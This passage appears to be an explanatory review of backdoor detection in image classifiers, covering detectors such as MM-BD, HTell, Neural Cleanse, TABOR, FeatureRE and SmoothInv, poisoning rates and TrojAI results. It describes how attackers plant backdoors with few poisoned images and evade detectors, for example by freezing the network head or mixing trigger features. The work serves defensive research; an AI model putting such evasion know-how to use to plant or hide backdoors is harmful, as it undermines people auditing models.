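$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[g_k(\hat{x}_n) - g_k(x_n)\big]$$

If $L_k$ exceeds a threshold for one class, the detector flags the network and names that class as the target. For example, if the changes raise the "airplane" logit by 40 on average and no other logit by more than 5, the most excitable neurons all lead to "airplane", even though the search did not favour that class.

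The search chooses neurons by how active they can become, so it can find a neuron that is inactive on clean photographs. The selection procedure in the human study would miss such a neuron. The search also doesn't run once per class, so it takes no longer for a network with more classes.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 with noise images. They tested ten backdoored and ten clean networks, which gives only 100 pairs of one backdoored and one clean network, so this AUC amounts to ranking one pair in the wrong order. The backdoored networks had 10% of their training data poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the AUC fell to 0.70, but the backdoor then worked only 30% of the time. On clean-label attacks, the AUC was 0.92.

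The altered parts of images from backdoored networks often showed the trigger's shape, such as a cross, while those from clean networks looked like random noise. The shapes sometimes differed from the trigger in colour and position. The researchers think this is because convolutional layers respond to a pattern in more than one place. They published example pictures but didn't test whether people who had never seen the trigger could identify it.

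This detector did even worse than MM-BD in the large comparison by Yu, Yin and colleagues. It detected 7% of the backdoored networks and flagged 9% of the clean ones, which is no better than choosing networks at random. They ran a reduced version on the two data sets with the most classes to save time, but the detector also did badly on CIFAR-10, where it detected 20% of the backdoored networks.

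### Do the pictures differ between normal and abnormal networks?

The detectors so far were designed to find backdoors. In *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), Denain and Steinhardt asked more generally whether a network's abnormal behaviour shows up in the pictures researchers use to understand it. They compared 24 abnormal ResNet-50 networks with 12 normal reference networks. Six of the abnormal ones had backdoors, and the others had different problems. They tried five visualisation methods and gave each network an anomaly score based on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. A network scores highly if its pictures differ from those of the reference networks.

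Only one of the five methods, called a caricature, synthesises images. The program records the activity that a photograph causes in one layer of the network, then optimises a new image to produce an exaggerated version of that activity. A caricature therefore shows how the network responds to a particular photograph, whereas class synthesis shows what the network associates with a label.

Caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks but missed most of the other subtle abnormalities. A second test checked whether the pictures could identify the inputs that cause the abnormal behaviour, which for a backdoored network are the images that contain the trigger. Caricatures were mostly close to chance at this, except when they used the deepest layer tested.

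A high anomaly score means only that a network's images differ from those of the reference networks. A harmless difference in training might also produce a high score, so images that are different enough to flag a network may not reveal why they differ. The test also needs normal networks for comparison.

### Detectors that do without the image

If the aim is only to flag a network, synthesising a whole image may be unnecessary. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes FreeEagle, a detector that optimises the values entering the later half of the network instead of pixels. It does this for each class and looks for one with an unusually high logit. This is input synthesis with the first half of the network removed, so it produces no image to inspect. In the comparison by Yu, Yin and colleagues, FreeEagle detected 35% of the backdoored networks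 and flagged 12.5% of the clean ones, performing about as well as MM-BD.

Yu, Yin and colleagues propose HTell, a detector that feeds random numbers directly into the network's head, the final part that turns features into logits, and averages the resulting probabilities. It involves no optimisation. If one class has an unusually high average, HTell flags both the network and that class. They reason that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that leads to the target class, so random points fall into it more often.

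Small differences in the head's weights can have a large effect on the output. The head of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, which HTell fills with random values between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. If the target class's weights are on average only 0.01 larger than another class's, the target's logit is higher by about $512 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 2.56$. After the softmax, the target's probability is typically about 13 times that of the other class.

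On 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell detected 99% of the backdoors and flagged 2% of the clean networks. It took about 0.013 seconds per network, compared with an average of almost seven minutes for MM-BD. However, its authors first set its thresholds using 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks, so "data-free" means only that it needs no images. Its rule for naming the target class also doesn't work directly on clean-label attacks, because the target may not stand out from the other classes. For these attacks, the authors compare the whole pattern of averages with that of clean networks.

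Yu, Fang and colleagues propose DFBScanner, a detector that looks for unusual weights and constants in a network's last layer without feeding the network any input. They report that it detects 97% of backdoored networks and flags 1% of clean ones. They explain that the last layer has to score the target class far enough above the others when an image contains the trigger, and that different networks achieve this in different ways. Some have larger weights for the target class, others a larger constant, and others only a few unusual weights. A detector that checks only the average weight therefore misses many backdoors.

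These results suggest that in many networks the evidence of a backdoor lies in the last layer, where it can be found without a search. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the last layer. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained clean networks, froze their heads and retrained everything else on poisoned data. The backdoors still worked, with little loss of accuracy on clean images, and HTell's detection rate fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on road signs. It recovered to about 90% when they fed the random values into the layers just before the head. An optimised image passes through every layer, so optimisation could still find the backdoor when the head is frozen, but it isn't guaranteed to.

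## What changes when very little of the training data is poisoned?

A backdoor can work reliably even when the attacker has poisoned very few training images, but detectors that rely on synthesised inputs tend to miss such backdoors more often. The miss rate also depends on the kind of trigger and the number of source classes, and most published comparisons vary several of these factors at once.

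In *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023), most attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time with only 1% of the training data poisoned. Earlier, *PiDAn* (2022), which presents a method for finding poisoned training images, reported that attack success fell to 65% on ImageNet photographs and 80% on road signs when 5% of the data was poisoned, a rate it treats as low.

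### How few images are enough?

Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate that still gave about 90% attack success. For a 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10, they list a rate of 0.1%, or 50 images. As an all-to-one trigger, the patch worked on 99.9% of test images, and the backdoored networks classified 91.6% of clean images correctly, the same as clean networks.

However, these figures match, to two decimal places, the success rate and accuracy that Wang and colleagues had published for the same attack with 500 poisoned images (1% of the training data). The figures for three other all-to-one attacks (a faint chessboard, one altered pixel and a blended patch) also match, even though the two papers again list different poisoning rates. Newly trained networks would almost never reproduce eight averages so exactly. The later table probably contains figures from the earlier one, so it's uncertain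 how well these four attacks work at the rates it lists.

Other results still suggest that 50 images can be enough. When Yang and colleagues used the patch as a one-to-one trigger, it worked on 92.2% of source images at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The earlier paper does not include the 92.2% figure. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, or 150 images, and their patch worked every time.

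The minimum poisoning rate depends on the data and the trigger. At the same 0.3%, Tajalli and colleagues' patch worked on 94% of images from Tiny ImageNet and 87% from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, they raised the rate to 2% for two faint triggers, an image warp and a reduction in the number of colour shades, because networks have difficulty learning such triggers from few examples. The colour trigger still worked only 69.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that it worked 99.6% of the time at a rate of 1%, so the minimum also seems to depend on how the network is trained.

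### Steering the search away from class features

Yang and colleagues designed class subspace orthogonalization to make weak triggers easier to detect. In the linear case, they kept the search from using any direction that occurs in the class's clean images, which left only the trigger. For deep networks, they applied the same idea to the activity of the last convolutional layer, but discouraged resemblance to the class instead of forbidding it.

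The method first identifies the features that the network uses to recognise the class. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers that the last convolutional layer produces for an image $x$, and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be about ten clean images of class $t$. The mask $M_t$ contains a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of $h$. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to solve

$$\min_{M_t}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell_t\big(M_t\odot h(x_i)\big)-\ell_t\big((1-M_t)\odot h(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

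Here $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $\ell_t$ is the classification error of the remaining layers on the resulting features. The first term is small if the features the mask keeps are enough for the network to recognise the class. The second term has a minus sign, so it favours masks whose discarded features are not enough for the network to recognise the class. The mask therefore ends up close to 1 for the features that matter to the class and close to 0 for the rest.

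The next step is to measure how closely a synthesised input $z$ resembles the class:

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(h(z),\,M_t\odot h(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. The maximum replaces negative values with 0. Without this step, the search could improve its score by producing features opposed to those of the class, which would not help it find a trigger. When Yang and colleagues left out the step, detection of one-to-one patches fell from 96% to 70%.

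Finally, the search looks for an input with a large margin and little resemblance to the class:

$$\max_z\ \big[\,m_t(z)-\lambda\, C_t(z)\,\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 400. After the search, the detector applies the usual MM-BD test to the margin $m_t(z)$ without the penalty. The test flags a network if one class's largest margin is far above those of the other classes.

Suppose that in both a clean class and the target class, an input full of class features reaches a margin of 250 and has an average similarity of 0.6 to the clean images. The penalty is 240, so the score is 10. In the target class, the search can instead use the trigger to find an input with a margin of 150 and a similarity of 0.1, for a score of 110. In the clean class, the best alternative might have a margin of 60 and a similarity of 0.1, for a score of 20. Both classes would have a margin of 250 without the penalty,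 but with it the target class has a margin of 150 and the clean class has a margin of 60.

Unlike MM-BD alone, the method needs clean images, but it works with very few. With five per class, it found 96% of the one-to-one patches and gave false alarms in 8% of runs on clean networks. With one per class, it found 84% and gave false alarms in 30% of runs. When Yang and colleagues gave 30% of the images wrong labels, the detection rate fell only from 96% to 90%. Blurring the images made no difference.

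Each class needs its own mask. With a single mask for all classes, detection fell to 88%. It fell to 74% when the researchers compared features at the ninth convolutional layer instead of the last.

An input found this way should contain less of the class and more of the trigger than an ordinary synthesised image, but the search uses no image prior, so the trigger could still look like noise. The experiments measured only whether the detector was correct, not whether a person could see the trigger.

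### Results at low poisoning rates

For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks with randomly chosen target classes. They also trained ten clean networks. They ran every detector five times on each network, from different random starts, so each percentage comes from 50 runs. Runs on the same network are likely to agree, so a difference of ten points could be due to a single network. The table shows how often MM-BD flagged the backdoor and identified the right target class on CIFAR-10, with and without the penalty.

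| Trigger | Rate, all-to-one | MM-BD | With penalty | Rate, one-to-one | MM-BD | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.1% | 82% | 92% | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Faint chessboard | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.2% | 32% | 78% |
| One altered pixel | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 68% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 5% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 52% | 84% |
| Image warp | 5% | 90% | 88% | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 5% | 76% | 84% | 3% | 10% | 48% |
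| Fewer colour shades | 1% | 0% | 36% | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| Clean-label attack | 5% | 30% | 76% | – | – | – |

On clean networks, the penalty cut MM-BD's false alarms from 14% of runs to 4%. On the other two data sets, it cut them from 24% to 14% for German road signs and from 22% to 12% for 40 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

The penalty helped most with one-to-one backdoors, raising detection from 33% to 66%, compared with a rise from 78% to 86% for all-to-one backdoors. These figures are averages over the seven triggers that appear in both halves of the table. Even with the penalty, the detector missed 80% of the one-to-one warps and almost two-thirds of the colour-reducing backdoors. Some attacks designed to evade detection were also much harder to find than ordinary ones.

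Yang and colleagues also tried the penalty with a search that maximises the logit, as basic input synthesis does, instead of the margin. This search did almost as well on one-to-one backdoors, averaging 63%, and had the same 4% false alarm rate. It did worse on clean-label attacks, finding 56%.

The penalty gave smaller gains with Neural Cleanse and PT-RED, two detectors that search for a trigger. On one-to-one backdoors, it raised Neural Cleanse's average detection rate from 47% to 60% and PT-RED's from 50% to 56%. Their false alarm rates remained around 30%. The penalty moved MM-BD from worst to best of the three on these backdoors.

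### The effect of the poisoning rate

The main table can't show how much the poisoning rate matters, because the rate differs from trigger to trigger. To test this, Yang and colleagues repeated four of the all-to-one attacks at a rate of 10%:

| Trigger | Lower rate | MM-BD, lower rate | MM-BD, 10% | With penalty, lower rate | With penalty, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image warp | 5% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
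| Pattern that varies with the image | 5% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Clean-label attack | 5% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Fewer colour shades | 1% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

Detection improved in every case as the rate rose. The colour-reducing trigger is the best evidence that the rate itself matters. At 1%, this backdoor already worked on 99.6% of test images, so it could hardly become more reliable, yet MM-BD went from finding none of these backdoors to finding two-thirds. This fits the linear softmax calculation, in which the trigger's weight keeps growing after the backdoor works. An attacker who uses the lowest rate that works avoids that extra growth.

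The other three attacks are harder to interpret. The warp worked on only 84% of test images when 5% of the training data was poisoned, so at 10% the backdoor may have become both more reliable and easier to find. A clean-label attacker can alter only images in the target class, which makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. If the 10% poisoning rate is a share of all training images, the attacker altered every image in that class and left the network no ordinary examples of it, which would explain why the backdoor is easy to detect.

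The clean-label backdoors of Wang and colleagues had poisoning rates from 0.4% to 25%. These must be percentages of the target class, since 25% of the whole data set would be more than the class contains. MM-BD detected the backdoors more often when the attacks were more successful, but attack success rose with the poisoning rate, so the experiment can't separate their effects on detection.

*HalluProbe* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six attacks on Qwen3-VL, a model that takes both images and text. Detection rose quickly at low poisoning rates, then levelled off in the same range as attack success, so a backdoor that works well is unlikely to be hard to detect. The colour-reducing trigger on CIFAR-10 does not follow this pattern, so the result for one detector and one kind of model may not hold for others.

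### The effect of the trigger

Some triggers are harder to find than others even at the same poisoning rate. At 10%, with nine source classes and the same network design, MM-BD found 98% of the warping backdoors but 66% of the colour-reducing ones. Labelling also matters. At a stated rate of 5%, MM-BD found 98% of the dirty-label backdoors with blended patches but only 30% of the clean-label backdoors.

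The type of trigger can affect detection more than a large difference in the poisoning rate. MM-BD detected 66% of one-to-one patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but none of the one-to-one colour-reducing backdoors at 1%.

The penalty discourages class features, so it should help least when the network treats the trigger as if it were made of those features. This may explain why the colour-reducing trigger and the pattern that varies with the image remained difficult to detect. In a late layer, images with either trigger resemble the target class almost as closely as genuine members do. But images with the clean-label trigger have an average similarity of 0.22 to the target class, compared with 0.77 among genuine members. The penalty raised detection of that attack from 30% to 76%.

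Some clean-label attacks are also harder to detect than others. Yang and colleagues tested three more on CIFAR-10. MM-BD found all the backdoors triggered by a wave pattern, 76% of those triggered by a simulated reflection and 16% of those triggered by a pattern the attacker had optimised. With the penalty, the detection rates were 100%, 94% and 56%.

Detection can depend on the data set and the network design as much as on the trigger. With 1% of the training data poisoned, MM-BD found none of the colour-reducing backdoors on CIFAR-10, 62% on Tiny ImageNet and all of them on road signs. For patches in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it was right in 42% of runs, or 78% with the penalty.

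### The effect of the number of source classes

One-to-one backdoors are harder to find than all-to-one backdoors, even when the attacker poisons as many images. This is clearest with the warp, where MM-BD found 90% of the all-to-one backdoors and none of the one-to-one backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5%. The one-to-one warp had a higher attack success rate (91% compared with 84%), so the misses were not due to a weak backdoor.

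The earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues show a smaller effect. They used the same number of poisoned images for the one-source and nine-source versions of each CIFAR-10 attack, so only the number of source classes varied. Across five triggers, MM-BD found an average of 98% of the backdoors with nine source classes and 85% of those with one.

A backdoor with a single source class can be harder to detect even when more of the training data is poisoned. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the training data for the all-to-one pixel backdoor and 3% for the one-to-one version. MM-BD detected all of the all-to-one backdoors but only 68% of the one-to-one backdoors.

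The reason may be that some one-to-one triggers need features of the source class, which a search from random pixels lacks. If so, one-to-one backdoors should be easier to find when their triggers also work on classes that the attacker did not choose as sources. The results of Yang and colleagues fit this:

| One-to-one trigger | Success on other classes | MM-BD | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
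| Faint chessboard | 58% | 32% | 78% |
| Patch | 54% | 66% | 96% |
| Blended patch | 42% | 52% | 84% |
| One altered pixel | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 26% | 10% | 48% |
| Image warp | 4% | 0% | 20% |
| Fewer colour shades | 3% | 0% | 36% |

With the penalty, the detector found at least 78% of the backdoors for each trigger that worked on more than a third of images from other classes, and less than half for each of the other triggers. This is only a correlation across seven triggers. The three triggers in the bottom rows also change the whole image or vary with it, and the researchers planted them in a slightly different network design. Any of these differences could contribute to the result.

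### Comparisons between papers

Yang and colleagues also support their claim about low poisoning rates by comparing their results with those in other papers. For the trigger-search detector introduced in *UNICORN* (2023), they cite a detection rate of 95% on patches at a poisoning rate of 5%. In their own test at 0.1%, its detection rate was 54%. For BTI-DBF, another trigger-search method, they cite 100% at 5% and report 72% at 0.1%.

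This is weaker evidence than changing the rate within one experiment would provide. UNICORN found 80% of the one-to-one patches at the same 0.1% rate, so a low rate alone can't explain the 54%. It also flagged clean networks in 48% of runs, which suggests it worked poorly on these networks in general. BTI-DBF's result depends heavily on the threshold that Yang and colleagues added. With a stricter threshold, BTI-DBF found 12% of the all-to-one patches instead of 72%.

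MM-BD's detection results differ widely between papers, even at the same poisoning rate. At a rate of 2%, it detected 87% of one-to-one blended patches in tests by Wang and colleagues, but 52% in later tests by Yang and colleagues. For the one-to-one pixel backdoor, detection fell from 83% to 68%, even though the later tests used a higher poisoning rate, 3% instead of 2%. Yang and colleagues trained their networks for 100 passes through the data instead of 60, and their blended patch worked slightly less often, but it's unclear whether this explains the gap.

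### Does a low rate leave a fainter trace in the network?

If a low poisoning rate weakened the backdoor itself, the trigger should cause a smaller change inside the network. Tajalli and colleagues measured this change using the actual trigger on networks trained at different poisoning rates. One of their measures is how much the trigger changes the activity of the most affected channel in the last convolutional layer. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same feature at different positions.

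For patches on CIFAR-10, this change was 3.9 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 8.0 at 0.3%, so the trigger had a larger effect when fewer images were poisoned. Across patches, blended images and a style trigger on four data sets, the change was larger at the lower rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Most of these networks were trained only once, and retraining a network typically changes this measure by about 17%, so the smaller differences may be chance, but a doubling like the one for CIFAR-10 patches probably isn't.

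For the other six attacks tested at two poisoning rates, the change was usually smaller at the lower rate, and it was larger in only four of 24 comparisons. Some of those backdoors barely worked at the lower rate, but that doesn't explain every case. One clean-label backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked on 98.9% of test images at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, although the change fell from 6.23 to 2.15.

A lower poisoning rate can strengthen one trace of a backdoor while weakening another. When Tajalli and colleagues plotted the network's features for clean and poisoned training images, the two groups were usually less distinct at the lower rate. This was true even for patches on CIFAR-10, where a score for how well the groups separate (maximum 1) fell from 0.51 to 0.36.

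*BackdoorBench* (2024) suggests a possible explanation for why the change in a single channel sometimes grew. It examines how easily a backdoor can be removed at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, and proposes that pruning, which deletes suspicious neurons, becomes harder at higher rates because more neurons take part in the backdoor. If a low rate concentrates the backdoor in fewer neurons, each may have to respond more strongly. Neither study tested this explanation, but it would be consistent with MM-BD's misses, because a strong response in a few neurons doesn't guarantee that the target class has an unusually large maximum margin.

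A faint trace can also mean that the backdoor never worked. When Tajalli and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate on Imagenette from 5% to 0.3%, the largest channel change for the colour-reducing trigger fell from 59 to 0.4, but the attack success rate also fell, from 74% to 1%. Chance in training can also weaken both the backdoor and its trace, even at a fixed poisoning rate. When they trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images warped, the success rate ranged from 64% to almost 100%, and the two networks with weaker backdoors showed smaller traces. A missed backdoor is therefore evidence of a detector's weakness only if the trigger works in the network being tested.

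## Does searching for a trigger work better than synthesising a class?

Searching for a trigger works well on patch backdoors and, unlike class synthesis, gives the inspector a pattern to test on real photographs. But the search needs real images and an assumption about the trigger's form, and it often recovers only part of the trigger.

Researchers call this approach trigger inversion. With a road-sign classifier, the inspector no longer looks for the image that scores highest for "speed limit", but for one small change that makes the network label photographs of many other signs as speed limits. In its simplest form, the search adds the same pattern $\delta$ to $n$ photographs and solves

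$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_t(x_i+\delta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{size}(\delta)$$

### What the photographs and the size penalty do

Noise that fools a deep network on one photograph often depends on that photograph's content and fails on others. A pattern that lowers the average loss over hundreds of varied photographs has to work almost regardless of their content. Training gives an all-to-one trigger this property. In a linear classifier, however, averaging doesn't change which patterns can shift the logits, because an additive pattern shifts them by the same amount on every image.

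The size penalty, which counts changed values, helps even in the linear case. In the earlier example with a limit on pixel values, the 27 values of the patch raise the logit by about 8. Class features need about 216 values to raise it as much, so the penalty is about eight times smaller for the patch. If the trigger covers the whole image, its weights are smaller than those of the class features, and the penalty no longer favours it.

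Averaging over many photographs helps less when the backdoor is one-to-one, meaning that it changes the label of only one source class to one target class. A sticker that works only on stop signs lowers the loss on few of the photographs, so the inspector may have to search separately for each pair of source and target classes. There are 90 such pairs with ten classes and 1,806 with 43.

### Neural Cleanse

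Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse in 2019, and many later detectors keep its basic design. It represents a trigger by a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the trigger covers each pixel, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the colours:

$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

The small-trigger experiments of Zhao and colleagues used a similar mask but took the colours from an existing picture. Neural Cleanse proceeds as follows:

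1. Choose a class $t$ as the suspected target and collect clean images of other classes.
2. Cover every image with the same mask and pattern.
3. Adjust $m$ and $\Delta$ by gradient descent to minimise the average of $-\log p_t(\tilde{x})$ plus $\lambda\|m\|_1$, where $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values.
4. Raise $\lambda$ while the pattern works on enough of the images, and lower it otherwise, so that the mask shrinks as far as it can without losing its effect.
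5. Record the final mask size and repeat the search for every class.
6. Check whether any class has an unusually small mask.

The last step, judging each mask by comparing it with the others, is necessary because the search returns a pattern for every class, even in a clean network. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *TABOR* that each pattern is only a local minimum, which may have nothing to do with a planted trigger.

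Suppose a ten-class network gives mask sizes of 9, 52, 58, 61, 66, 70, 74, 79, 85 and 96 pixels. The median is 68. The distances from the median are 59, 16, 10, 7, 2, 2, 6, 11, 17 and 28, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 10.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 15.6, which estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The smallest mask is 59 pixels below the median, or 3.8 estimated standard deviations. The usual cut-off is 2, so the inspector flags the network and names the class with the 9-pixel mask as the target.

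With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same mask would score only 2.4, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation. But the test can still miss a backdoor. If the smallest mask were 40 pixels instead of 9, it would score 1.8 and the network would pass. In this example, the test misses any backdoor whose mask is larger than about 37 pixels, however reliably the backdoor works.

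The cut-off also does not adjust for the number of classes, unlike the test in MM-BD. If clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the median. At least one class would then look suspicious in about 20% of clean networks with 10 classes and about 63% of those with 43. It is therefore not surprising that Yang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse gave false alarms in around 30% of runs.

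### TABOR and larger triggers

Guo and colleagues looked at the false patterns that Neural Cleanse found in road-sign networks. Some were scattered or very large, some covered the sign itself, and some contained the real trigger but extended well beyond it. TABOR adds a penalty for each of these faults:

- The first penalty grows with the size of the mask and with any colour left outside it.
- The second adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours a compact mask.
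- The third requires the network to recognise the original object after the program has blanked out the masked area. This rules out patterns that work by hiding the object.
- The fourth requires the pattern to produce the target class on its own, without a photograph behind it.

The fourth penalty reintroduces some input synthesis into the search. It should remove irrelevant pixels around a trigger, but it could also favour a small piece of the target class's ordinary features.

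TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, compactness and three success rates. The rates measure how often the pattern changes the label, how often removing it restores the correct label, and how often its most important pixels alone produce the target class.

The researchers tested 20 triggers on German road signs and 20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers were plain squares and Firefox logos of different sizes, always near a corner of the image. The table gives averages over each set of 20.

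| Data | Method | Share of the recovered area that lies on the trigger | Share of the trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | Neural Cleanse | 60% | 43% |
| Road signs | TABOR | 92% | 52% |
| ImageNet | Neural Cleanse | 56% | 4% |
| ImageNet | TABOR | 82% | 33% |

TABOR usually found the right place but only part of the trigger. On ImageNet it recovered an average of 53% of the squares' area and 13% of the logos'. Trigger size alone does not explain how much it recovered, because it found 93% of each 60-by-60-pixel square but only 41% and 44% of the two 100-by-100 squares. Its two worst results for logos were 1% of a 20-by-20 logo and 4% of an 80-by-80 one.

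A likely reason is that part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. The poisoned training images always contain the complete logo, so nothing in training teaches the network to ignore half a logo. Once the search finds a part that works, the size penalty discourages adding the rest, and a large, detailed trigger has more that can be left out. This may also be why TABOR's images meant so little to people in the study of 12 ImageNet backdoors, where the patches measured 64 by 64 pixels.

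Guo and colleagues report that TABOR flagged the backdoored networks and passed the clean ones, while Neural Cleanse missed many of the backdoors. However, TABOR usually also reported extra backdoors for classes the attacker hadn't targeted. The researchers consider this harmless because the network really is backdoored, but an inspector who wants to see the trigger would have to work out which of several patterns was planted.

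When a network had two triggers for the same class, both methods flagged the network but recovered only one of the triggers. After the researchers retrained each network to ignore the recovered trigger and searched again, TABOR found the second trigger in the road-sign network but not in the ImageNet one.

### Triggers that are not patches

A mask and a pattern cannot express a warp or a colour filter, because warps and filters change each photograph differently. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore look for what triggered images have in common inside the network. They argue that if a trigger works on any photograph, a small set of internal features must take nearly the same values in all triggered images, while the other features can vary. The triggered images then lie close to a hyperplane in feature space.

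Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, $A$, turns an image into features, and the second part, $B$, turns features into a label. A second network, $F$, takes a photograph and returns an altered version of it. The search adjusts $F$ and a mask $m$ over the features to solve

$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \ell_t\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot A(x) + m\odot \bar a\big)\Big)$$

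where $\bar a$ is the average of the features of the altered photographs and $\ell_t$ is the classification error for class $t$. In other words, the program copies a few feature values from altered photographs into ordinary ones and checks whether the label changes to $t$. Three limits keep the solution plausible: an altered photograph must stay close to the original, the selected features must hardly vary among altered photographs, and the mask can cover only about 5% of the features. If the copied values produce the target class more than 80% of the time, FeatureRE flags the network.

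The researchers compared FeatureRE with several detectors on CIFAR-10, including TABOR, K-Arm (a faster relative of Neural Cleanse) and ABS (which first looks for neurons that can switch the label). They used 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks for each trigger. The table gives the percentage of networks that each method classified correctly, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Trigger | TABOR | K-Arm | ABS | FeatureRE |
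|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 93 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Colour filter | 55 | 50 | 83 | 93 |
| Image warp | 50 | 73 | 78 | 93 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 50 | 55 | 58 | 95 |

All four methods did well on patches, so the search space made little difference there. On the other triggers, TABOR was at or near chance, and K-Arm did little better except on the warp. An attacker can still weaken FeatureRE by training the network with a penalty that mixes the trigger's features with ordinary ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues did this, FeatureRE's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The penalty also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean images from 94% to 87%, which might arouse suspicion.

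UNICORN, the trigger-search detector that Yang and colleagues also tested, keeps the mask and pattern but lets the search choose where to apply them. It learns a transformation $\phi$ from pixels to some other description of the image, replaces part of that description, and converts the result back to pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\Delta\big)$$

If $\phi$ leaves the pixels unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. If $\phi$ turns the image into a set of waves, a faint regular grid becomes a change to only a few waves, so the size penalty no longer counts against it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that UNICORN's recovered triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average, across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This figure doesn't measure whether the recovered triggers look like the attacker's.

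Before searching for a trigger, BTI-DBF learns which internal features the network needs to label clean images correctly, much as the class masks of Yang and colleagues do. It then trains a generator to alter images so that those features stay the same and the remaining ones change. This method doesn't require specifying the trigger's shape, but it may fail to separate the trigger from the class if the network represents both with the same features.

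### SmoothInv and the single photograph

SmoothInv is the closest of these methods to basic input synthesis. It starts from one real photograph instead of random pixels and climbs towards the target class, with no mask, no separate pattern and no averaging over many photographs. To keep out static, it climbs a smoothed classifier like the one described earlier, with one addition:

$$\bar p_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\,p_t\big(D(x+\varepsilon)\big)\,\big]$$

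Here $D$ is a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take a clean photograph of a class other than the suspected target.
2. Make several copies and add different random noise to each.
3. Run the copies through the denoiser and then through the suspect classifier, and average the probabilities of the target class.
4. Follow the gradient of this average back to the photograph's pixels and change them slightly.
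5. If the total change exceeds a fixed Euclidean norm, scale it back, then return to step 2.
6. Subtract the original photograph from the result to see the recovered pattern.

The denoiser matters because an ordinary classifier was not trained on noisy images and may label them badly. Denoised copies look more like its training photographs, so the average reflects its normal behaviour. The random noise partly replaces the variety of a set of photographs, since a pattern has to work on every noisy copy.

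The limit on the total change also favours the trigger. Turning a photograph of a dog into a convincing ship requires large changes across much of the picture, while adding a small patch changes only a small area. If a patch reliably makes the classifier output "ship", adding it is probably the way to raise that class's probability with the least total change.

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023), which introduced SmoothInv, reports that the recovered patches work as triggers and look extremely similar to the real ones. But the method does not work on image warps, photo filters or imperceptible patterns adapted to each image. The paper suggests that a limit on the Euclidean norm suits only patches. This makes sense for a warp, because moving edges slightly changes many pixels by large amounts, in different places in each photograph. For a very faint pattern,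 the denoiser is probably another obstacle, because it may remove the pattern along with the noise.

### The TrojAI tests

The largest body of independent testing comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and organised rounds in which research teams submitted detectors for networks of many kinds. Reese and colleagues list trigger-inversion results from 17 rounds, five of them on image classifiers. These are the AUCs for those five rounds:

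| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

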